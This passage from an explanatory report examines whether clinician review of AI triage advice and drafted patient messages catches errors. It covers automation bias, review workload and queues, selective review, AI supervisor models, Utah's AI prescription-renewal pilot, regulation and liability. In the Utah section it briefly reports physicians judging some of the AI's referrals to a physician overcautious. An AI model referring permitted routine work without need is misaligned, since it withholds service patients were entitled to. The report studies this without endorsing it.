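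None of the studies described here reports all three numbers for triage advice sent to real patients. Using Biro and colleagues' one-third in the formula gives a useful warning, but that fraction comes from only four errors in a simulation. The formula also counts every harmful answer equally and leaves out harm caused by waiting for the review.

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch can change with the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, even if the reviewers are as careful as before. As another invented example, suppose that 10 of the 30 dangerous drafts contain a false statement and 20 leave something out, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the false statements and 35 percent of the omissions. They catch 8 and 7, or half of the 30. If an update to the AI removes every false statement, the same reviewers catch 7 of the remaining 20, or 35 percent. The number of dangerous drafts that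 reach patients falls from 15 to 13, but a manager who looked only at the catch rate might think the reviewers had become careless.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

One proposed remedy is for reviewers to read the patient's account and record a disposition before they see the AI's draft advice. This should prevent the draft from shaping their first opinion. Sánchez includes this step in a description of how clinicians should rely on AI, which is presented as a framework and not as a tested method.

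The evidence for having clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's is indirect. The physicians in Seoul wrote their own notes first, and most of them then removed the invented splint. The ophthalmologists in the English study of Dora decided each patient's care without seeing Dora's decision. Neither study compared this order with showing the AI's view first. Forming a view first also requires clinicians to do most of the work again, and a clinician whose first impression is wrong may reject a correct draft because of it. Results from Lopez and colleagues suggest also keeping the clinician's opinion from the AI until the AI has given its answer.

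Another proposal is to keep reviewers alert by planting errors among the real drafts. The experiments offer little evidence that frequent errors are enough to do this. Biro and colleagues' doctors missed most of the errors, though 4 of the 18 drafts they reviewed contained one. The radiologists gave many wrong ratings, though 12 of the 40 suggestions they saw were wrong. Immediate feedback on missed errors might help reviewers, but these experiments were not designed to test that.

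Planted errors would still help a service measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. A service normally sees only the errors its reviewers catch, so it can't work out what share they miss. If it plants 100 known errors and the reviewers catch 40, it can estimate that they catch about 40% of errors of that kind. The planted set would need to include omissions as well as false statements, and the software would have to block any planted message that a reviewer approved.

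Highlighting uncertainty could direct reviewers to the riskiest drafts if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. But neither ChatGPT Health's stated confidence nor AMIE's was a useful guide to whether it was right, so a display based on those numbers would direct attention almost at random. It could even do harm if reviewers became less careful when they saw no warning, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when the AI marked nothing.

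DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial, led from Lahore, of a more elaborate display, which shows physicians a baseline figure for the accuracy of ChatGPT-5.1's advice and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The display is meant to make physicians check doubtful advice more closely, so its usefulness would depend on how reliably the colours flag the AI's errors.

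Asking the AI the same question several times may give a better signal of its uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average rate at which models repeated the potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. But this method works only for errors the model makes inconsistently. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses, so a majority vote would have kept the mistake.

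The same researchers also tried telling the models that the clinician was uncertain. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. It is an easy precaution for a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion, but it doesn't help a doctor notice an error in a finished draft.

Showing the AI's reasoning is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez points out that an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A link to the transcript line where the patient mentioned a symptom would be easier to check, but it could not show a question the AI never asked.

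Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether trained doctors are still vulnerable when they can choose whether to use an LLM. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received deliberately wrong suggestions for three of its six cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

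Limiting reviewers' workload would plausibly help them catch more mistakes, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Sánchez notes that people become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or handling many cases, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to check. On the NHS 111 line, clinicians were more likely to give a low triage rating to someone who was later admitted to hospital if the call was very short or came after midnight. None of these findings shows how many drafts a clinician can safely review in an hour.

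Editing an AI draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), so having a draft ready doesn't by itself justify a high limit on reviewers' workload. A service could look for a safer limit by planting the same kinds of errors in drafts during light and busy shifts and finding the workload at which reviewers begin to miss more of them.

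## What does checking cost, and can a health system check only the risky answers?

AI drafts save clinicians some writing but give them more to read, and three studies of working clinics showed no clear time savings. A chatbot that already answers patients directly takes up no clinician time, so checking its answers would be entirely extra work.

### Minutes per message

The best measurements come from clinics where an LLM drafts replies to patients' messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,679 replies. It compared 52 primary care doctors, who got access to GPT-4 drafts at different times, with 70 doctors who had none. Doctors with access spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies.

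In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) put the increase in length at about 18 percent and report that most of the doctors edited drafts to remove inaccuracies or recommendations for an appointment. Deleting a recommendation for an appointment is a triage decision, even though it can look like tidying up, because it lowers the level of care advised.

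*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading, writing or overall reply time among 162 clinicians, though they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians used the AI draft for 58 percent of messages. They wrote faster when they used it but took longer to start, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. Across 35 studies of AI drafts, Guo and colleagues found that many clinicians felt less burdened but measured time savings were inconsistent.

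All these clinicians would have had to answer the messages anyway, so breaking even means that the AI adds no time to their work. For a chatbot that has no clinician, the same result would mean adding as much clinician time as it takes to write the whole reply.

It is also unclear how long a safe check takes. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), experienced doctors took about 20 minutes per case to judge decisions made at an online clinic that uses K Health's AI. They were scoring two sets of decisions and reading the transcript of a video visit, so an everyday check should be quicker, but two minutes may be optimistic.

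### What 1,000 checks achieve

At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours. In the invented example used earlier, 30 of the 1,000 drafts are dangerous, and reviewers catch 18 of them but make 5 good answers harmful. The table shows how much time reviewers spend, again with invented inputs.

| Per 1,000 answers | Dangerous drafts caught | Hours per draft caught | Fall in harmful answers | Hours per harmful answer avoided |
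|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 18 | 1.9 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Reviewers catch only a third | 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Safer AI, same reviewers | 3 | 11 | None (a rise of 2) | – |

Spending less than two hours of a clinician's time to catch a dangerous error seems worthwhile. If each review took 20 minutes, the figure in the first row would be 18.5 hours. The last row matters more in the long run, because catching each error takes more clinician time as the AI improves.

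None of the studies described here compares the cost of the same AI service with and without a clinician's check. The telephone triage results cover clinicians' decisions and patients' hospital visits, so they don't give a cost per error caught either. Even a good cost study of telephone triage might not apply to AI triage. NHS 111's clinicians mostly lower the urgency, which can save the cost of an emergency visit, whereas a reviewer looking for an LLM's under-triage would mostly add visits. Those visits may be well worth paying for, but the benefit is to patients' health and may never appear in the budget that pays the reviewers.

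### How quickly a queue builds up

The wait for a review depends on how busy the reviewer is. For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average time before the review starts:

**average wait = arrivals per hour ÷ (reviews per hour × (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour))**

The formula assumes that answers arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average (in an exponential distribution), and that the reviewer takes cases in order without breaks. If reviews average two minutes, the reviewer can handle 30 an hour. When 24 answers arrive each hour, the average wait is 24 ÷ (30 × 6) hours, or 8 minutes. When 28.5 arrive, an increase of 19 percent, the average wait is 28.5 ÷ (30 × 1.5) hours, or 38 minutes, which is almost five times as long.

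Some patients wait much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, about 1 patient in 25 waits more than half an hour at the lower rate, and about 1 in 5 waits more than an hour at the higher one. Waits would halve if every review took exactly two minutes, but would be longer if messages came in bursts, as they might on a Monday morning.

To keep waits short, a lone reviewer has to be idle for part of the shift, which a manager under pressure may see as waste. Large services can shorten waits by having reviewers share a queue. If ten reviewers share 285 answers an hour, each is as busy as the lone reviewer with 28.5 an hour, but the average wait falls to about 3 minutes. A small clinic with one doctor on duty at night can't do this.

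Reviewing every health answer from a general chatbot would take an unmanageable amount of clinician time. OpenAI counts 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health. Reviewing one answer a day for each of them would take 1.3 million hours, or about 167,000 eight-hour shifts, every day. NHS 111's clinicians make about 21,000 assessments a day, which would fill about 450 shifts even at ten minutes each, an invented figure. Many questions to ChatGPT aren't about urgency, but checking answers for only one person in ten would still take almost 17,000 shifts a day.

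### Holding back only the reassurance

Waiting for review is most dangerous for a patient who should already be on the way to hospital. A service could therefore release "go to the emergency department" at once and hold only less urgent advice for review.

In the invented table at the start, an AI system sends 170 of 1,000 people to urgent care and tells the other 830 that they don't need it. All 20 under-triaged patients are among the 830. If the service releases the urgent advice immediately and reviews only the rest, the 80 seriously ill people whom the AI judged correctly don't have to wait for a reviewer. Reviewers still have to read 830 answers, so this rule removes the worst delays but reduces the work by only 17 percent.

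Because patients see urgent advice before reviewers do, the rule also prevents reviewers from wrongly lowering its urgency, as some NHS 111 clinicians did. But 90 people in the example go to hospital needlessly. That number might be smaller for some chatbots, since in the Mount Sinai test ChatGPT Health did not send anyone to the emergency department who could have stayed at home.

NHS 111 gives no second check to most callers whom its software marks for self-care, the group whose advice the rule would hold back.

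The 20 patients the AI got wrong would still wait in the queue behind people with colds. A service could immediately send everyone a list of symptoms that mean they shouldn't wait. This would probably help some of them, but many participants in the Oxford trial failed to use correct information a chatbot had given them.

### Choosing which answers to hold

To cut the workload substantially, a service has to send some reassuring answers without review. It could, for example, hold for review every answer to a message that mentions chest pain, pregnancy or insulin, and send the rest. Guo and colleagues describe several programs that sort patients' messages by risk and urgency, and one live trial in which automatic routing shortened response times and reduced the number of staff interactions. But sending a message to the right member of staff is less risky than deciding that nobody needs to read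 it. Kaur and colleagues point out that little research or guidance exists on which messages are safe to automate.

A symptom filter also depends on the patient mentioning the symptom, so it would have missed the diabetic patient who wrote only about vomiting. It may miss some groups more than others. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that triage systems developed mainly on majority-language patients may give too little priority to people who describe their symptoms differently. A filter with the same fault would skip clinician review for these patients, who most need it.

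A health system can also choose which answers to check by how uncertain the AI is. K Health's system estimates the probability that a patient needs an emergency department. When the estimate falls in a middle range, the system suggests that the doctor consider an emergency referral and withholds all its other recommendations. It did this in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, or 21 percent. The estimate comes from statistical models trained on past visits, not from asking a chatbot how sure it is.

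Every K Health patient in the study went on to a video visit with a clinician, so the system never released advice based on its confidence alone. The researchers excluded the 133 visits in which the AI was uncertain, so they can't say whether those were riskier. In the remaining 461 visits, where the AI was confident, expert doctors rated 2.8 percent of its recommendations as potentially harmful. A service that released confident recommendations unchecked would have sent patients about 13 of these.

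The same experts gave that rating to 4.6 percent of the treating physicians' decisions, so replacing the AI's advice with a physician's would not necessarily have been safer. The uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlap. K Health paid for the study, its employees took part in the rating process, and the raters knew which decisions were the AI's.

Whatever the filter, its misses multiply with the reviewers' misses:

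**share of dangerous answers stopped = share the filter finds × share the reviewers catch**

If the filter finds 70 percent of the dangerous answers and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, the service stops 42 percent of all dangerous answers. This table applies those invented rates to the earlier example and assumes that the filter holds 200 of the 1,000 answers for review and that reviewers spoil 5 in every 1,000 answers they see.

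| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 held |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 33 hours | 7 hours |
| Dangerous answers stopped, out of 30 | 18 | 12.6 |
| Good answers spoiled | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful answers sent | 17 | 18.4 |
| Hours per dangerous answer stopped | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Selective review does better here than you would expect from the 42 percent figure. It takes a fifth of the work of full review and sends out only slightly more harmful answers, because reviewers see fewer good answers that they could make worse. That advantage would disappear if most of the answers reviewers make worse were difficult cases that the filter holds for review anyway.

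A service could also use the saved time to read each answer more slowly. At ten minutes for each of the 200 answers, the reviewers would work the same 33 hours as before. To stop 18 of the 30 dangerous answers, they would have to catch 86 percent of the ones they saw. Even perfect reviewers could stop only 21, because the other nine would never reach them.

The service may not notice those nine. If it audits a random 5 percent of the 800 released answers, the sample has a 63 percent chance of containing none of them. The filter would then look perfect, and the service might hold even fewer answers.

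### Asking a second AI to check the first

An AI reviewer could read every answer within seconds and pass only the doubtful ones to a clinician. Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents talk to patients by phone, uses more than 30 supervisor models to assist the model that holds the conversation. The supervisor models check matters such as medicines, laboratory values and whether to transfer the patient to a human.

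The company's own paper, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, gives these error rates:

| Task | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring patients to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Medicines | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

If these figures are right, the supervisors remove about 99 percent of the errors in deciding when to involve a human, far better than doctors did when they reviewed drafts in experiments. But the developer measured its own product, so an outside audit of the same calls would be more convincing. Some of the tasks also have a definite answer, such as the dose on a prescription, unlike deciding whether an asthma patient can wait until tomorrow.

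As the last row shows, the supervisors did not reduce mistakes in hearing medical words, a limit that any second reader faces. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin with such mistakes. The full system was better at asking patients to clarify what they had said, with an error rate of 2 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the main model alone.

The company also reports a "clinical safety score" of 99.9 percent across more than ten million calls. If this means that one call in 1,000 was unsafe, there were about 10,000 unsafe calls.

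A second chatbot may also share the first one's blind spots. For example, when Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer freely about the asthma patient without test results, every answer scored as under-triage. As an invented example, suppose both AIs misjudge 10 of the 30 dangerous cases in the same way, and the second catches 90 percent of the other 20. It would catch 18 of the 30, or 60 percent. A developer who had tested it only on errors the models don't share would expect 90 percent.

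The second AI would be safer if it could hold extra answers for a clinician but never release one that another rule had held. It could then add work and delay but couldn't remove a check. The work would still be considerable for a very large service. If the AI held answers to 1 in 20 of ChatGPT's 40 million daily users, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 clinician shifts a day.

### Utah's plan to relax the check in stages

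The American state of Utah is testing whether physicians can review less as evidence about an AI system builds up. The system comes from Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and an online clinic, and it renews existing prescriptions. This is not triage, but the AI has to decide whether a patient can safely continue a medicine or needs a physician's attention first. The signed terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

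| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The plan therefore begins with a validation stage that the AI must pass and ends with a retrospective audit of a sample. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement counts patients rather than prescriptions.) An LLM also reviews every interaction, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any stage. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

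TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who thought that 69 percent of these referrals were appropriate and the rest overcautious.

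These percentages give a rough real-world test of selective review. For every 1,000 requests, the AI correctly referred about 193 to a physician and recommended renewal for about 65 others where the physician wanted more information. The AI's filter caught about 75 percent of the cases that needed a physician's attention, close to the invented 70 percent used above. Under stage 2, those 65 renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician asked for the missing information. Physicians would see only about three to seven of them under stage 3.

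Most of the 65 were probably not dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found ways to misuse the system, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

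The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample is small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two clinicians who read the same incomplete account can make the same mistake.

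The early stages are also too small to rule out rare harm. If physicians found no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, and if they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The agreement lists measures to track, including how often physicians and the AI agree, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next stage.

Sampling would find a rare problem slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month, two of them are dangerous, and physicians review a random 5 percent. Each month's sample has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the dangerous renewals. If physicians recognise 60 percent of the dangerous renewals they read, they would take about 17 months on average to find the first one. A complaint from a patient or pharmacist might reveal the problem sooner.

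In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot rather than wait for its later stages. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill decision. That reason will no longer apply once renewals go out before a physician reviews them. Officials have since made changes, including removing one drug from the approved list and tightening the requirements for health records and continuity of care.

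Doctronic has a financial reason to relax physician review. It charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a physician's time cost a hypothetical $150 an hour, a two-minute review would cost $5, more than the fee. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 renewals would take 333 hours, while reviewing a 5 to 10 percent sample would take 17 to 33 hours.

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal when Fierce Healthcare described the pilot, so its results don't yet show how safe renewals would be under lighter review. Utah has nevertheless approved similar pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Staged release may also be harder for triage. Utah could limit Doctronic to a list of about 190 medicines that a clinician had already prescribed, but a triage service can't choose in advance which conditions its patients will have.

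### When waiting or going without is worse

A gate can do more harm than good if patients give up before they get an answer. In the invented table of 1,000 people, the unchecked AI sends 80 of the 100 urgent patients to urgent care. Reviewers who caught 60 percent of the 20 misses, and made no mistakes of their own, would raise this to 92. But if more than 13 percent of the urgent patients left the queue and stayed at home, fewer than 80 would get care, which is worse than having no gate, even before counting the harm to those who waited.

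Releasing urgent advice at once avoids this problem. The 80 patients get their advice immediately, regardless of the queue, and each additional patient the reviewers reach in time also benefits.

For some people, the alternative to AI advice is no medical advice. Doctronic's proposal to Utah says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that some counties have no primary care doctors. A patient who can't renew a prescription may stop taking the medicine. The approved list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots. Delaying a renewal could be dangerous, but so could renewing it for someone who had started to bleed.

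This is a serious argument for letting AI do more, but it holds only if the AI's advice improves on what people would otherwise do, which it did not in the Oxford trial of 2024 chatbots. Utah's officials had heard of benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but said they did not yet have robust evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues also report that younger, wealthier and better-educated patients use online consultations more, so the people with the least access to a doctor may not be the first to gain.

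Checking also takes time that clinicians could spend seeing patients. The 33 hours needed to review 1,000 answers would cover about 130 appointments of 15 minutes each. In the first example, that time prevents 13 harmful answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how ill those 130 patients are, and a county with one doctor might reasonably decide differently from a city hospital.

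## What do regulators require, and who is responsible for a missed error?

Most rules on AI medical advice don't require a clinician to approve it before the patient reads it. Some instead provide an incentive for clinician review, such as lighter regulation or an exemption from labeling messages as AI-written. The table summarizes five American and European rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Must a clinician approve the advice first? |
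|---|---|
| US federal guidance on decision-support software | No, but review can help exempt some software from device rules |
| US federal policy on symptom checkers | No |
| California's AB 3030 | No, but review removes the duty to label the message |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | Yes, for certain outputs |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems (postponed) | No, but people must be able to oversee the system |

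### When a clinician's review changes the rules

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software has to meet four conditions:

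1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients does not meet the third condition. Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

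For urgent cases, a developer probably couldn't meet the fourth condition by sending the advice to a physician first, as g-AMIE does. The FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

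In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that recommends either conservative treatment or seeing a surgeon for chronic low back pain, if a clinician reviews the recommendation. It still regulates the same software as a device when it is used for acute back pain after an injury. It also regulates software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

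A general triage system handles both emergency and non-emergency patients, and nobody knows which a new patient is until the triage is done. The system would therefore probably count as a medical device even if a clinician approved every message. The FDA gives clinician review the least weight in emergencies, where an approved mistake can do the most harm.

For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends telling the clinician which information the recommendation used, how the developer tested the software, and which data are missing. Hua and colleagues wanted a similar list of unknowns in the summary for the vomiting patient. But these recommendations cover the product's design, and a developer could follow all of them and still have reviewers who miss most errors, as those in Biro and colleagues' experiment did. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in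 some cases".

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington sees a smaller change, noting in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

### Where consumer chatbots stand

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules on some software that may meet the definition of a medical device, because it considers these products lower risk. Its list of such products includes two kinds of symptom checker. One uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. The other uses a questionnaire to recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. Makers of listed products don't have to apply for review before sale or register with the agency, according to FDA's *Device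 Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*.

A rule-based symptom checker fits those descriptions well, but it is less clear that a chatbot does. Although both do much the same task when they choose between home, a clinic and the emergency department, a chatbot has no fixed questionnaire and can also suggest a dose of medicine. The policy behind the list, FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (September 2022), came out two months before ChatGPT.

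Developers can also describe their products as aids to general wellness. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is not a device. According to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules if the software links lifestyle to the risk of certain chronic diseases. The wellness category covers a chatbot that helps someone plan meals or sleep better, but it doesn't cover triage. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product loses this status if it refers to specific diseases or prompts the user to take a specific clinical action. It may suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful when a reading is outside the usual range, but it can't name a condition or call the reading abnormal. "This could be ketoacidosis, go to the emergency department" breaks both parts of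 the rule, even though the patient may need to hear it.

OpenAI relies on a different claim, that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this claim doesn't keep the product from being a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, its marketing and how customers use it. Martin and Peile note that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbot about their health, and they treat the lack of safeguards against using ChatGPT Health for diagnosis as part of its design.

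That last step is debatable, since a company can fail to prevent a use without intending it. OpenAI's launch announcement is better evidence of intent, because in it the company offered help with judging urgency, which is triage regardless of the disclaimer about diagnosis.

Even if Martin and Peile are right, the FDA could decide not to enforce the rules. If it did enforce them, OpenAI would have to produce evidence about the product. Gathering that evidence might have exposed the asthma error before release, but the rules would not require a clinician to review ChatGPT Health's advice before it reaches each patient.

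### What the FDA is considering

The FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its main idea as judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. This approach would treat software under continuous clinician supervision differently from software working alone. The FDA paper also discusses how to weigh under-triage against over-triage, and whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to professionals.

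The FDA is also considering testing these products somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors. A developer would first show in benchmark tests that its product has the necessary knowledge and behaves safely, then confirm this in realistic conditions. The second stage could include a full clinical study or a trial run on real cases that doesn't affect care.

After release, clinicians might review a sample of outputs. According to the September issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the agency is asking whether monitoring of this kind could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. This would be a retrospective audit, like the last stage of Utah's prescription pilot, and could be just as slow to find rare errors. Patients and companies were among those who sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should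 the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### California and Illinois

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. It covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). These messages must state that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a human health care provider reviews the message first (LegalFina, *Section § 1339.75*). State medical boards handle violations by doctors, while violations by facilities are handled under their licensing law, according to LexBlog.

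The California rule lets a clinic choose between labelling an AI-drafted message and reviewing it. This is sensible if the review is careful, but if the reviewer only glances at the draft, the patient gets no warning and very little protection. The faulty drafts that doctors sent unedited in Biro and colleagues' experiment could have gone out under this rule with no mention of AI.

AB 3030 also seems to leave out most of the chatbot advice people receive, such as ChatGPT's answer to someone asking about a headache at home, because that advice doesn't come from a clinic or a doctor's office.

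Illinois comes closest to requiring professional review of AI advice before it reaches patients. Its 2025 law on AI in therapy requires licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations before using them. Because the law is limited to therapy, it doesn't apply when a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain.

States have also begun to act against chatbots under older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The law firm reads the state measures as allowing AI to support care, and sometimes deliver it, as long as licensed humans remain accountable. Accountability is a looser requirement than approval; in the Utah pilot, for example, a physician has to approve renewals in advance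 for only the first 250 patients.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act treats emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems will have duties on risk management, testing, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, which Mukundan and colleagues list by article. Article 14, on oversight, covers whether the people supervising a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. A hospital could satisfy that with live supervision, so the article doesn't require clinicians to review advice before it reaches patients. These duties were not yet binding in late 2026 because an amending law, known as the Omnibus, had postponed them.

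EU data protection law also gives people some protection against consequential automated decisions, but it is unclear how far this covers triage. It seems to apply more clearly when a hospital system puts a patient at the back of the queue than when a chatbot suggests staying at home, because the patient can ignore the chatbot's advice.

In the United Kingdom, the MHRA regulates medical software, and it regulated Babylon's symptom checker while it was in use. The NHS doesn't generally require a clinician to approve triage advice. For example, clinicians don't check most of the self-care advice that NHS 111 gives.

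Alamoudi and colleagues propose that general practices build more protection into the software, including a prompt that makes staff actively decide in high-risk borderline cases. They also propose reviewing a triage system whenever its sensitivity differs by more than 5 percent between groups of patients. Such reviews depend on practices finding out what happened to patients, which few studies of AI triage have done.

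### Who answers for an approved mistake?

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts "see a doctor in 24 to 48 hours" for the woman with early ketoacidosis. The AI's note leaves out her nausea, which is in the transcript. The clinic expects its physicians to complete a review every two minutes. The physician reads the note but not the transcript and approves the message. By morning the woman is in intensive care.

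In a negligence case, a court would usually ask whether a reasonably competent colleague of the physician would have opened the transcript. Thirst and high glucose in someone with type 1 diabetes are good reasons to ask about ketones, whatever the note says, so the physician may well be at fault. Fault is harder to establish if every colleague works at the same pace and skips the transcript too. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can find that a whole profession has been careless.

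The clinic may be responsible because employers generally answer for their employees' negligence. It may also have been negligent itself, since it chose the software and set the two-minute pace. It might argue that it couldn't have known the notes were unreliable. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said no American health system can validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. If he is right, clinics are relying on products they can't check. That is a problem for patients, and it may not excuse the clinic.

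The patient could sue the developer, claiming that software which drops a key symptom is defective or that the developer failed to warn the clinic about omissions. The developer would probably reply that it sold a drafting tool and that a physician made the decision. American courts have long accepted a similar argument from drug makers, who can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor. Courts have not settled whether this argument extends to AI that writes the advice itself.

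A court may divide the blame among all three. The patient would also have to show that the right message would have changed what happened to her, which could be difficult if she had already decided not to go to hospital that night.

The lawsuits against OpenAI don't resolve these questions, because no clinician reviewed ChatGPT's replies. In one, a Florida man with a blood clot in his lung says that ChatGPT told him to "wait it out". Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* says his case could set a precedent on who is responsible when a chatbot gives advice that might lead to a malpractice claim if a doctor gave it. Five suits that families brought against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises were settled in January 2026. Holland & Knight expects the settlements to influence how companies assess their risks, but settlements don't create precedent, so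 the claim that those chatbots should have been able to escalate a crisis to a clinician remains untested.

Handler reports that more than 60 experts convened by the medical journal JAMA warned that responsibility will become harder to divide between developer, institution and clinician as AI becomes more autonomous. Doctors might also be sued for declining to use an AI tool if it becomes standard practice.

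### Is the reviewer there to catch errors or to take the blame?

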